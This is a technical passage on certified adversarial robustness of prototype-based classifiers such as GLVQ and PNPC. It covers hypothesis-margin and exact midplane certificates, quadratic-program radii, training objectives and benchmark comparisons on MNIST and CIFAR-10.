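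The gap in accuracy on MNIST between GLVQ (83.6%) and robust soft LVQ (0%) exaggerates the effect of the loss. That GLVQ model uses the ℓ∞ distance, the same norm that limits the attack, while robust soft LVQ uses Euclidean distance. Saralajew and colleagues also attacked their Euclidean GLVQ model with ℓ∞ perturbations, and its accuracy at size 0.3 was only 10.5%, so most of the gap at this size comes from the choice of distance.

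A large difference remains when both models use Euclidean distance. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1, accuracy is 81.6% for GLVQ and 6.0% for robust soft LVQ. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 1.58, it is 67.6% for GLVQ and 15.7% for robust soft LVQ. This is consistent with the loss explaining the difference, but the models also differ in their decision rule, their number of prototypes and the criterion the experimenters used to select each model.

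### What "tight" means

Saralajew and colleagues call the hypothesis margin a tight lower bound on the size of an adversarial perturbation, and Khan and colleagues repeat the phrase. "Tight" here means that the bound is exact for at least some inputs. It is exact, for example, when the input coincides with a prototype, because the midpoint between the input and w⁻ then lies on the border at exactly the certified radius. The bound therefore can't be improved by multiplying it by a constant greater than 1, because it would then be false for such an input.

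Real inputs rarely coincide with a prototype, and tightness in this sense says nothing about them.

The paper also calls the bound empirically tight, because certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were close in the ℓ∞ experiments. The gap was 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it grew from 0.3 points at perturbation size 0.1 to 4.2 points at size 0.3. The ℓ2 results on MNIST don't support that description, since the gap is 33 points for GLVQ and 29 points for GTLVQ. Looseness in the certificate accounts for nearly all of the gap for GLVQ, whose exact robust accuracy is 67.1%.

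### Rejecting suspect inputs

The certificate described so far covers later changes to an input known to be clean. In use, a classifier may receive an input that someone has already altered. Saralajew and colleagues propose rejecting the input unless its hypothesis margin is greater than ε.

The rule works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes an input x by at most ε and obtains an input x̃ with a different label. Then x is also within ε of x̃, so the certified radius of x̃ can't be greater than ε, and the rule rejects x̃.

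The rule has perfect recall for attacks that stay within ε and change the label, meaning that it catches all of them. It isn't guaranteed to catch larger perturbations, which may push an input so deep into another class's region that its margin is large again. Nor is it guaranteed to catch ordinary mistakes, because the classifier may mislabel an unaltered input with a large margin.

The drawback is that the model also rejects harmless inputs. On the unperturbed MNIST test images, the ℓ∞ GLVQ model rejects about 20% at ε = 0.3 and about 6% at ε = 0.1. The accuracies imply that 3.0% of all images are correctly classified but rejected at ε = 0.1, so roughly half of the rejections prevent a wrong label. At ε = 0.3, the corresponding figure is about 17% of all images, so most of the rejected images would have been labelled correctly. Many of the rejected images also look ambiguous to people.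 Most of the rejected nines, for instance, are close to a prototype of a four.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that such a rule can only identify inputs guaranteed not to be adversarial, and can't detect adversarial examples. The objection is right, and it matters when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a rule that rejects 20% of harmless inputs raises about 200 false alarms for each attack.

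An attacker can also try to have a harmless input rejected. A perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by at most ε, so a correctly classified image is sure to be accepted only if its original margin was above 2ε. At ε = 0.1, 88.5% of the MNIST test images meet this condition, so under any attack of that size the system accepts at least that share with the right label. It accepts at most 3.7%, its clean error rate, with a wrong label. At ε = 0.3, an image would need a margin above 0.6, but no margin can exceed 0.5 if the prototypes' pixel values also lie between 0 and 1, so no image is sure to be accepted.

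### Objections and limits

The paper by Saralajew and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. According to the meta-review, two of the four reviewers placed it marginally above the acceptance threshold and two marginally below. The area chair recommended acceptance and asked the authors to address the remaining questions, including the relationship to nearest-neighbour classification.

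In 2019, Wang and colleagues published a method for certifying nearest-neighbour classifiers. A reviewer of Saralajew and colleagues' 2020 paper thought that prototype classifiers differ little from these once training has fixed the prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues replied in the final paper that the earlier method covers only classifiers with Euclidean distance and three norms for the attack, and that it is orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer also thought that the extension to seminorms would be easy, and Voráček and Hein's short proof supports this. They also confirm that the earlier method applies to learned prototypes. The 2020 method was new mainly in its generality and in how little computation it needs. Another reviewer wanted more credit for Crammer and colleagues, who introduced the difference of distances.

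The reviewers also questioned the claim that the guarantees surpass those of other certification methods for neural networks. Among the methods in the tables, they surpass only CAP, and only on MNIST at ℓ∞ size 0.3. GTLVQ ties with CAP on MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, and CAP does better on MNIST at ℓ∞ size 0.1 and in every test on CIFAR-10. Interval bounds certify more than GLVQ throughout, and the reviewer who raised the point noted that they are also very efficient.

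Two reviewers considered images the wrong test for prototype classifiers and suggested tables of measurements with few features. The paper added three such datasets and compared GLVQ with four ensembles of decision trees or stumps (trees with a single split). GLVQ used the ℓ∞ norm and 4 to 8 prototypes per class. The table shows GLVQ and the ensemble with the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Test inputs | GLVQ: clean | GLVQ: certified | Best ensemble: clean | Best ensemble: certified |
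|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 137 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 154 | 74.7 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 69.5 |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 271,617 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 93.1 | 78.6 |

GLVQ is level with the best ensemble on all three datasets. The gaps in the first two rows are one and two patients, so only the RNA data, with a sampling error of about 0.3 points, could have revealed a small difference. The reported GLVQ results are also the best certified ones from several training runs of each model, which favours GLVQ slightly. These results support GLVQ better than the image experiments do, because here it gives up little or no accuracy for a certificate that takes little compute.

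The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't improve on the state of the art for images and will probably have difficulty with large photographs unless suitable features are extracted first. It also notes a limit that follows from the proof, which is that the certificate directly covers only perturbations measured with the classifier's own distance. One reviewer asked why anyone would need seminorms. The reply was that learned distances such as that of GMLVQ are seminorms, but strong guarantees in a learned distance need not mean robustness in the norms that attackers commonly use.

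## Tighter and exact certified radii

The hypothesis margin certifies only about half of the MNIST test images on which the 2020 GLVQ model is actually robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58. The certificate is weak because its proof uses only the triangle inequality. Under Euclidean distance, the border between two prototypes is flat, and the distance from a point to a flat surface has a simple formula. When both the classifier and the attacker use Euclidean distance, this formula gives larger certified radii with little extra computation, and a longer computation gives the exact radii.

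### The distance to the border between two prototypes

Let x be correctly classified, with only two prototypes, w⁺ and w⁻. A perturbation δ takes x to the border or across it if

‖x + δ − w⁻‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − w⁺‖².

When both sides are expanded, the term ‖δ‖² cancels, and the condition becomes linear in δ:

2δ·(w⁻ − w⁺) ≥ (d⁻)² − (d⁺)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most 2‖δ‖·‖w⁻ − w⁺‖. It reaches this value when δ points in the direction from w⁺ to w⁻. The shortest perturbation that reaches the border therefore has length

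((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖).

This is the exact sample margin, not a bound. Its numerator factors into (d⁻ − d⁺)(d⁻ + d⁺), so dividing the sample margin by the hypothesis margin gives the earlier ratio, (d⁺ + d⁻)/‖w⁺ − w⁻‖.

In the running example, with w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (4, 0) and x = (1, 3), the gap between the two margins widens if x moves parallel to the border, to (1, h) for larger h:

| h | d⁺ | d⁻ | Hypothesis margin | Exact distance |
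|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.04 | 0.02 | 1 |

Both distances grow with h and become nearly equal, so half their difference shrinks towards 0. The border hasn't come any closer.

High-dimensional data usually have this problem. Only one direction, the line through the two prototypes, affects which of them is nearer. An MNIST image has 783 other directions, and any deviation along them adds to both distances. Even a small typical deviation of 0.2 in each of these directions gives a combined h of 0.2 × √783 ≈ 5.6. With the prototypes still 4 apart and the border still at distance 1, the hypothesis margin is then 0.33, a third of the exact distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same calculation gives 0.18.

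### Many prototypes

With more than two prototypes, a certificate based on midplanes has to check every wrong prototype, because the nearest one, w⁻, may not give the nearest midplane. Suppose the running example gets another prototype of the wrong class at (3, 7). It is 4.47 from x, while (4, 0) is 4.24 away, so w⁻ doesn't change and the formula still gives 1. But the midplane between (0, 0) and (3, 7) is only 0.66 from x, so a radius of 1 is too large. The hypothesis margin remains valid because its proof uses only the fact that every wrong prototype is at least d⁻ from x.

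Let u be any prototype of the right class and v any prototype of another class. The distance from x to their midplane is

ρ(u, v) = (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖u − v‖),

or 0 if x is already closer to v than to u. No perturbation shorter than

min over v of ( max over u of ρ(u, v) )

can change the label. To make the classifier choose a particular v over the right class, an attacker must bring x closer to v than to every right prototype. That means getting past all the midplanes between v and the right prototypes, so the perturbation is at least as long as the largest of these distances. This explains the maximum over u. The attacker is free to choose whichever v is easiest to reach, which explains the minimum over v.

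Voráček and Hein prove the bound in this order and also use it in the slides for their 2022 conference talk, but one passage of the paper takes the minimum over right prototypes and the maximum over wrong ones. That version can give a radius that is far too large. Suppose the right prototype is at (0, 0), the wrong ones are at (4, 0) and (100, 0), and the input is (1, 0). The midplanes between the right prototype and the two wrong ones are at distances 1 and 49 from the input. The correct order gives a radius of 1, while the swapped order would certify 49.

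The min-max bound is never below the hypothesis margin. For each v, the maximum over u is at least ρ(w⁺, v). The distance between w⁺ and v is at most d⁺ + ‖x − v‖, so ρ(w⁺, v) is at least (‖x − v‖ − d⁺)/2. This lower bound is smallest for v = w⁻, where it equals the hypothesis margin, (d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

The same argument gives a faster way to compute a valid radius. A model with 400 prototypes for each of ten classes has 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million pairs (u, v) for every input. Fixing u = w⁺ and taking the minimum of ρ(w⁺, v) over the wrong prototypes requires only 3,600 values, and the resulting radius is still at least as large as the hypothesis margin. Classification already computes the distances from x, and the distances between prototypes can be stored in advance. Saralajew and colleagues object that the 2019 nearest-neighbour method is much slower, but this applies to the exact computation,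 not to this bound.

The min-max bound can still be smaller than the exact radius. Take x = (0, 0), right prototypes at (2, 2) and (2, −2), and a wrong one at (4, 0). The hypothesis margin is (4 − 2.83)/2 = 0.59. The midplanes between the wrong prototype and each right one are both at distance 1.41 from x, so the min-max bound is 1.41. The closest point on the midplane between (2, 2) and (4, 0) is (1, −1), but its label is still correct because it is closer to the right prototype (2, −2) than to (4, 0). To change the label, x has to pass both midplanes, and the nearest point where it can do so is their intersection at (2, 0), so the exact radius is 2.

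This suggests a test for whether the bound is exact. Let u and v be the pair that determines the bound, and let x\* be the point on their midplane closest to x. If x\* is at least as close to v as to every right prototype, then x\* is on the decision boundary and the bound can't be improved. In the example, x\* = (1, −1) fails the test.

### Exact radii from quadratic programs

The exact radius requires treating all the midplanes of a wrong prototype together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, did this with one optimisation problem for each wrong prototype v:

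minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to δ·(v − u) ≥ (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²)/2 for every right prototype u.

Each constraint requires x + δ to be at least as close to the wrong prototype v as to one prototype of the correct class. Other wrong prototypes need no constraints, because x + δ is also misclassified if it is closer to one of them. The exact radius is the length of the shortest solution δ over all v.

These quadratic programs are convex, since the objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear, so known methods solve them in polynomial time. This was unexpected, because the corresponding problem is NP-hard for ReLU neural networks and for tree ensembles. Computing the Voronoi diagram would also give the answer, but it takes time exponential in the dimension. A quadratic program avoids this by finding the closest point of a region without listing its faces and corners.

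Wang and colleagues showed that a perturbation along a straight line from x to an example of another class can be longer than necessary by any factor. Earlier work on attacks had claimed that the smallest perturbation always lies on such a line. In the running example, moving from (1, 3) straight towards (4, 0) crosses the border at (2, 2), after a distance of 1.41, while the shortest distance to the border is 1.

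Every quadratic program has a dual, a second problem that approaches the same optimum from below. It has one multiplier λ_u ≥ 0 for each right prototype. With a_u = v − u and c_u = (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²)/2, the dual is to maximise

D(λ) = Σ λ_u c_u − ½‖Σ λ_u a_u‖².

For any non-negative multipliers with D ≥ 0, √(2D) is a lower bound on the length of a perturbation that reaches v. A program can therefore stop early and still have a valid certificate, as long as it has such a bound for every v. Any δ that satisfies the constraints is a successful attack, and its length is an upper bound on the minimum length needed to reach v. The two bounds are equal at the optimum.

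If only one multiplier may be non-zero, the largest value of √(2D) is ρ(u, v), so restricting the dual to one midplane at a time gives the min-max bound. In the example with right prototypes (2, 2) and (2, −2), the vectors a_u are (2, −2) and (2, 2), and both c_u are 4. Setting one multiplier to 0.5 and the other to 0 gives D = 2 − 1 = 1 and a radius of √2 ≈ 1.41. Setting both to 0.5 gives D = 4 − 2 = 2 and the exact radius of 2, with perturbation Σ λ_u a_u = (2, 0).

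A multiplier is non-zero only if the solution lies on its midplane. For the nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, where each problem has thousands of constraints, Wang and colleagues found an average of about 50 non-zero multipliers. They therefore start with all multipliers at zero and repeatedly adjust the one that should give the largest improvement. In a test with a tenth of the training images, this method was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers.

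They also avoid solving most of the quadratic programs. An MNIST image x has one for each of the roughly 54,000 training images v of other classes. They go through these training images in order of distance from x and skip any v for which some ρ(u, v) exceeds the length of the shortest perturbation found so far. This left an average of 2.5 quadratic programs to solve per image, which took 8.3 seconds. Without the sorting, 25 remained and solving them took 37 seconds.

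On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the mean exact radius of the nearest-neighbour classifier was 1.49. The min-max bound averaged 1.37, or 92% of the exact value. An attack that moved each image straight towards a nearby image of another class needed an average perturbation of 1.85, which would overstate the classifier's robustness by about a quarter.

### Restricting pixels to the permitted range

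The perturbations considered so far may produce points that aren't images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the shortest perturbation that reaches the border may make a black pixel negative. Voráček and Hein therefore required every pixel of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. This requirement can't make the shortest perturbation any shorter, so the certified radius stays the same or grows.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.1, 0) with prototypes w⁺ = (0.1, 0.3) and w⁻ = (0.7, 0), the distance to the midplane is (0.36 − 0.09)/(2 × 0.671) = 0.201. The closest point on the midplane is (0.28, −0.09), which is not a valid image because its second pixel is negative. The closest valid image on the midplane is (0.325, 0), at distance 0.225, so considering only valid images increases the radius by 12%.

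For a single midplane, δ is a multiple of w⁻ − w⁺ when pixel values are unrestricted. If they must stay between 0 and 1, each pixel still changes in proportion to its entry in w⁻ − w⁺, but stops when it reaches 0 or 1, while the others continue until the image reaches the midplane. Sorting the pixels by when they stop gives the solution in O(n log n) time for n pixels. The exact problem gains two linear constraints per pixel and remains a convex quadratic program.

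Restricting perturbations to valid pixel values should increase the certified radius on MNIST, since most of its pixels are black and can only get brighter. The larger radius covers only valid images, so a deployed system has to reject inputs with pixel values outside the valid range.

### The certification algorithm

Voráček and Hein combined these steps so that the expensive programs run as rarely as possible. For a correctly classified input x, the algorithm works as follows:

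1. Find w⁺, the nearest right prototype.
2. For every wrong prototype v, compute s(v) = ρ(w⁺, v) with the closed formula, ignoring the pixel range.
3. Compute the distance with the pixel range for the v with the smallest s(v). Do the same for another v only if its s(v) is below the restricted distance already found, since the restriction never shortens a distance. Keep the smallest result, λ, which is a valid certified radius.
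4. Take the point that attains λ and compare its distances to the prototypes. If it is at least as close to its wrong prototype as to every right one, λ is exact and the algorithm stops.
5. Otherwise, solve the quadratic program for that wrong prototype. The length of the solution, μ, is an upper limit on the exact radius. (This μ is unrelated to the relative distance difference.)
6. Go through the remaining wrong prototypes. Skip v if s(v) is at least μ. Otherwise solve its quadratic program, stopping early if the dual shows that the solution will be longer than μ. If the solution is shorter, it becomes the new μ.
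7. When no wrong prototypes are left, μ is the exact radius.

In the example with x = (0, 0) and right prototypes (2, 2) and (2, −2), suppose there are three wrong prototypes and no pixel range. The two right prototypes are equally near x, and the algorithm picks (2, 2) as w⁺.

| Wrong prototype | s(v) | Quadratic program | μ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (−6, 0) | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
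| (0, 10) | 5.58 | Skipped | 1.75 |

The certified radius λ is 1.41 after step 3, and the exact radius is 1.75. The prototype with the nearest midplane is not the one that takes the smallest perturbation to reach, so the algorithm can't stop after the first quadratic program. It can skip (0, 10) because the midplane for that prototype is further away than the size of a perturbation already found to change the predicted class.

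### Radii and computing times on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Voráček and Hein compared the bounds on the MNIST test set, using their own model, PNPC, with 4,000 prototypes.

| Method | Mean radius (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
| Midplane bound, any perturbation | 1.86 |
| Midplane bound, pixels between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact, pixels between 0 and 1 | 1.99 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the triangle inequality with the distance to a midplane. Using the pixel range adds 5%, and solving the quadratic programs adds less than 2%. The factor of almost five between the first two rows probably overstates how weak the hypothesis margin is for other models, because PNPC's training maximises the midplane bound and does not encourage a large hypothesis margin.

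The 2020 GLVQ model is a fairer test because GLVQ training favours large hypothesis margins, at least relative to the distances. Voráček and Hein computed exact radii for the same prototypes, which raised the model's certified accuracy on MNIST at perturbation size 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1%. About 3,270 robust images had previously gone uncertified. The 2020 attack had left an accuracy of 67.6%, so it failed to find a successful perturbation for only about 50 of the images where one existed.

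The improvement is smaller on CIFAR-10. At perturbation size 36/255, the GLVQ model's certified accuracy rises from 38.1% to 41.5% when the radii are computed exactly, just below its 41.6% accuracy under attack. The hypothesis margin was already large enough to certify most of the robust images at this small perturbation size.

In the 2020 comparisons on MNIST, GLVQ's proven accuracy was 10 percentage points below that of convex outer polytopes. With the new figure, GLVQ is 23 points ahead of them and within 2 points of stability training with noise. Its proven accuracy is now also higher than GTLVQ's, but this is weak evidence about which is more robust, because GTLVQ's figure still comes from the hypothesis margin and its accuracy under attack is higher than GLVQ's. The midplane formula doesn't apply to GTLVQ, since the border between two subspaces is generally curved.

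Tighter certificates take longer to compute. For PNPC, the midplane bound with the pixel range takes 33 seconds on the full MNIST test set, while exact radii take about half a second per image, or roughly an hour for the whole set. A faster use of the midplane bound takes under 2 seconds and certifies 67% of the images against perturbations of size 1.58, where the exact robust accuracy is 73.0%.

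The test in step 4 settles 33% of the correctly classified MNIST images for PNPC and 73% of the CIFAR-10 images for GLVQ. For the rest, the algorithm solves an average of 1.8 and 1.4 quadratic programs per image, respectively. Without pruning, it would solve one for each wrong prototype, or 3,600 and 1,152 per image. The midplane bound rules out almost all the candidates, so it is useful even to someone who wants only exact radii.

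### Why the gain is small for ℓ∞

When the classifier and the attacker both use the ℓ∞ norm, sharper bounds increase the certified radius only slightly. For a model trained with ℓ∞ distance on MNIST, Voráček and Hein report a mean radius of 0.3545 from the hypothesis margin. Using the exact distance to the border between pairs of prototypes raises it to 0.3560, and also accounting for the pixel range raises it to 0.3616. The total gain is 2%, compared with a factor of five for PNPC under ℓ2.

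The hypothesis margin is based on the worst case, in which a perturbation of size r increases d⁺ by r and reduces d⁻ by r. Under ℓ2, this is possible only if x lies on the segment between the prototypes.

Under ℓ∞, the distance from x to a prototype is the largest difference at any pixel, and a perturbation of size r can shift every pixel by r. The difference that determines d⁺ and those that determine d⁻ usually occur at different pixels, so an attacker can increase the first and reduce the others at the same time, achieving the worst case with a single perturbation.

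The formula for two prototypes makes this precise. Suppose w⁺ and w⁻ differ at every pixel, and let e be the largest amount by which a pixel of x deviates from w⁺ in the direction of w⁻. For a correctly classified x, the formula simplifies to

exact distance = (d⁻ − e)/2.

The exact distance differs from the hypothesis margin only in using e instead of d⁺, the largest deviation from w⁺ in either direction. For w⁺ = (0, 0, 0), w⁻ = (5, 1, 1) and x = (1, 0.5, −2), d⁺ is 2 and d⁻ is 4. The largest deviation points away from w⁻, so e is 1, and the exact distance is 1.5 while the hypothesis margin is 1. If the second pixel were 2 instead of 0.5, e would also be 2 and the exact distance would equal the hypothesis margin. With hundreds of pixels, at least one large deviation from w⁺ is likely to point towards w⁻, so e is usually close to d⁺. More pixels therefore tend to make the hypothesis margin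 tighter under ℓ∞, although they make it looser under ℓ2.

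## Training for a larger certified radius

Certificates measure the robustness of existing prototypes, but training can also produce larger certified radii if its objective includes the radius or something close to it. GLVQ does this indirectly, with a cost that Sato and Yamada designed for other reasons. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues compared that cost with a hinge loss aimed at a chosen perturbation size. In 2022, Voráček and Hein trained PNPC, their provably robust nearest-prototype classifier, by maximising the tighter midplane bound.

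### Three objectives

Let θ = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 be the hypothesis margin of a training example, and let r be its min-max midplane bound. Each objective is an average over the training examples.

| Objective | Term for one example | Examples that move prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ cost (minimised) | (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻) | All |
| Hinge loss (minimised) | max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε) | Those with θ below ε |
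| PNPC (maximised) | min(r, R) | Those with r below R |

The hinge loss equals 2·max(0, ε − θ). It is zero when an example's margin θ is at least ε, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. Misclassified examples have negative margins, so they always add to the loss.

PNPC's objective has the same form. Since min(r, R) = R − max(0, R − r), maximising the capped average is the same as minimising a hinge loss on r with threshold R. The two objectives therefore differ only in the bound they use. The GLVQ cost has no threshold, so an example continues to influence the prototypes however large its margin.

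The earlier example with a fixed border shows how the three differ. Class A has examples at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and class B has examples at (3, 3) and (3, −3). The two prototypes lie on the horizontal axis at equal distances from (2, 0), so the border never moves. Within each column, all four examples have the same value. The GLVQ column uses squared distances, as before, and R is at least 1.

| Prototypes | GLVQ cost | Hinge, ε = 0.5 | Hinge, ε = 1 | PNPC |
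|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | −0.18 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (4, 0) | −0.29 | 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| (−1.16, 0) and (5.16, 0) | −0.32 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| (−8, 0) and (12, 0) | −0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

With ε = 0.5, the hinge loss reaches zero once the prototypes are about 3.6 apart, and training stops. With ε = 1, the loss keeps falling as the prototypes move apart but never reaches zero, because the hypothesis margin stays below the sample margin of 1. PNPC's objective is the same in every row because the distance to the border is the same.

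### How each objective moves the prototypes

The hinge loss, like the other losses on the hypothesis margin, does not satisfy Sato and Yamada's convergence condition, and Saralajew and colleagues warn that training with it can be unstable.

For PNPC with Euclidean distance and no pixel range, the gradient has a simple form. Let u and v be the right and wrong prototypes that determine r, and let x\* be the point on their midplane closest to the example. Differentiating the midplane formula gives the steps

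u ← u + γ(x\* − u) / ‖u − v‖

v ← v − γ(x\* − v) / ‖u − v‖,

where γ is the learning rate. These are the directions of LVQ2.1 with the nearest border point in place of the example. Because x\* is equally far from u and v, the two steps have the same length, but they hardly change the distance between the prototypes. In the running example, with u = (0, 0), v = (4, 0) and x = (1, 3), the point x\* is (2, 3). A step with γ = 0.1 moves the prototypes to (0.05, 0.075) and (4.05, −0.075). The distance from x to the border rises from 1 to 1.16, and the prototypes are still 4.00 apart.

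Squaring the distances doesn't change the predicted labels, but it changes the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero. Saralajew and colleagues used squared distances whenever they trained with the Euclidean norm, including for the GTLVQ model on MNIST, which had a hinge loss with ε = 1.58. Unless the threshold is also rescaled, which the paper doesn't mention, the loss becomes zero when (d⁻)² − (d⁺)² reaches 2ε. The margin is then ε/(d⁺ + d⁻). If the two distances add up to 10, an example stops contributing to the loss once its margin reaches 0.158, a tenth of the intended value.

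### Why PNPC needs a cap and a sign

Without the cap, training could give a few examples very large radii while shrinking those of many others. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, with three examples of class A at 0 and one of class B at 4, and training can put the border at any point b. The signed distance to the border is b for each class A example and 4 − b for the class B example, so the sum is 4 + 2b. This sum grows without limit as b increases, even though the class B example is misclassified once b exceeds 4.

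With a cap of R = 2, the best border is at b = 2, halfway between the classes. With R = 3, it is at b = 3, which leaves the single B example a radius of 1. With R = 5, it is at b = 5, and the B example is misclassified. The cap prevents runaway values, but its size also determines how much radius the smaller group loses to the larger one.

The sign is needed for misclassified examples. Their certified radius is zero by definition and stays zero when the prototypes move slightly, so they would provide no gradient. Voráček and Hein instead use the negative of the distance the example would have to move to be as close to a prototype of the right class as to the wrong one. In the running example, an input of class A at (3, 3) is on the wrong side of the border and gets the value −1. Moving the border towards the input raises this value, so training can correct the mistake.

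### The objection to GLVQ's division

Voráček and Hein argue that their objective has a direct interpretation, which GLVQ's objective loses because of the division. If misclassified examples count as zero, the average of min(r, R) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size, from 0 to R. For example, with R = 1.5, three correctly classified examples with bounds of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 and one misclassified example give an average of (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.7. Certified accuracy is 75% up to 0.3, 50% from there to 1.0 and 25% from there to 1.5, so the area is also 0.225 + 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.7.

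The signed form weakens this interpretation slightly. If the misclassified example is 0.5 beyond the border, the training objective is 0.575 instead of 0.7. The objective never exceeds the area, and it equals it only when no training example is beyond the border.

The objection to GLVQ doesn't apply to the 2020 hinge loss. Minimising this loss maximises the area, up to ε, under the curve of accuracy certified by the hypothesis margin against perturbation size.

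### The 2020 comparison of losses

An objective that is easy to interpret does not always produce the best classifier. Saralajew and colleagues trained ℓ∞ models on MNIST with the GLVQ cost and with hinge losses for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They report that the GLVQ cost often gave the highest certified accuracy at almost every perturbation size, although it does not target a specific size. Except for the GTLVQ model on MNIST, the image models they reported use the GLVQ cost.

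The comparison may have disadvantaged the hinge loss. On images, Saralajew and colleagues always set its threshold to the perturbation size the model had to withstand. An example then stops affecting training once its margin reaches that size, which leaves no reserve for test inputs slightly further from the prototypes. They searched for the best settings on the three tabular datasets. The hinge loss did best on two of these, both times with a threshold above the perturbation size (0.45 for perturbations of 0.3 on the breast cancer data, and 0.05 for perturbations of 0.025 on the RNA data). The GLVQ cost did best on the diabetes data.

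In the same experiments, the certified accuracy of an ℓ∞ model for MNIST at 0.3 kept rising after its clean accuracy had levelled off. Clean accuracy doesn't change when the margin of a correctly classified image grows. Saralajew and colleagues regard the result as an argument against stopping training when clean accuracy no longer improves, and they trained their image models for the full 1,000 passes through the data.

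Kohonen's manual had recommended stopping early because test accuracy eventually declined, but its advice addressed only the older rules and clean accuracy. Instead of choosing between the two recommendations, a developer can track certified accuracy on a validation set and keep the best model.

### A thesis on the two normalisations

Boa (2023), in *Comparison of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization learning dynamic and numerical stability*, set out to compare a "Crammer-normalization" with a "Hein-normalization". The thesis gives no separate formula for either, but the first appears to be the division by d⁺ + d⁻ in the GLVQ cost, and the second appears to be PNPC's cap on the margin. Boa uses "numerical stability" to mean that small errors or perturbations barely affect a model's performance, which in the experiments amounts to adversarial robustness.

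The thesis concludes that PNPC certifies larger radii but that GLVQ and GTLVQ are more robust. The Euclidean results on MNIST contradict the claim about robustness. At a perturbation size of 0.5, PNPC's accuracy is at least 90.3%, while GLVQ's is at most 69.4% and GTLVQ's is at most 72.1%. PNPC is also ahead at the four smaller sizes.

On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255, the lower bounds on robust accuracy are 10.0% for PNPC, 26.0% for GLVQ and 32.4% for GTLVQ. But PNPC's 10% is no better than always predicting the same class, and Boa trained it for only 10 epochs, compared with 100 for GLVQ. The original PNPC paper reports 41.9% robust accuracy at this size.

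Other figures in the thesis also suggest faulty runs. For an ℓ∞ GLVQ model on MNIST, Boa reports a certified accuracy of 10.7% for perturbations of size 0.1, compared with 93.3% for the 2020 model. Boa attributes the low results to settings such as fewer prototypes, but both GLVQ models seem to have had 128 per class. The thesis also reports that GTLVQ certifies 92.5% of the images at ℓ∞ size 0.5, which is impossible if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Every image is then within 0.5 of the same uniformly grey image, so a classifier can be robust at that size for only one of the ten digits.

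Boa attributes GLVQ's supposed advantage to its use of a seminorm, whereas PNPC uses a semi-metric. That can't explain a difference between two models that both use Euclidean distance, so the thesis doesn't show which objective is better.

### PNPC against GLVQ

The original models are better evidence. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on MNIST in per cent, using Voráček and Hein's sharper certificates for both classifiers. The ℓ2 certificates are exact.

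| Norm of classifier and attack | Perturbation size | PNPC | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 (clean) | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| | 1.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| | 1.58 | 73.0 | 67.1 |
| | 2 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 (clean) | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| | 0.1 | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| | 0.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| | 0.4 | 65.6 | 61.3 |

In ℓ2, PNPC is more accurate than GLVQ at every perturbation size and on clean images. In ℓ∞, GLVQ is more accurate except at 0.4. At each ℓ∞ size, the better model's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, so loose certificates don't explain the differences.

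Comparing results for the two norms helps separate the effect of the tighter midplane bound from the effect of the objective's shape. Under ℓ∞, the midplane bound is only about 2% larger than the hypothesis margin, so training PNPC is close to training with a hinge loss on the hypothesis margin. GLVQ's lead at 0.1 and 0.3 is therefore consistent with the 2020 finding that its cost usually beats the hinge loss. Under ℓ2, the two bounds differ by a large factor, and PNPC does better. This suggests that PNPC's advantage comes from the midplane bound rather than from the cap, but neither paper tested the two changes separately.

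The models in the ℓ2 comparison also differ in size, with 400 prototypes per class for PNPC and 256 for GLVQ. A GLVQ model selected by exact radii instead of hypothesis margins might do better than 67.1%.

On CIFAR-10, PNPC's advantage over GLVQ almost disappears, even though PNPC uses 800 prototypes per class and GLVQ uses 128. PNPC's clean accuracy is 49.2%, compared with 48.6% for GLVQ. Its robust accuracy is also slightly higher for ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255, at 41.9% compared with 41.5%, but for perturbations of 0.25 GLVQ is ahead, with 37.9% compared with 36.4%.

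### Certified neural networks

PNPC also certified more in ℓ2 on MNIST than the deterministic neural networks Voráček and Hein compared it with in 2022. The table shows accuracies in per cent at size 1.58. The certificates for the first three networks come from limits on the Lipschitz constant.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
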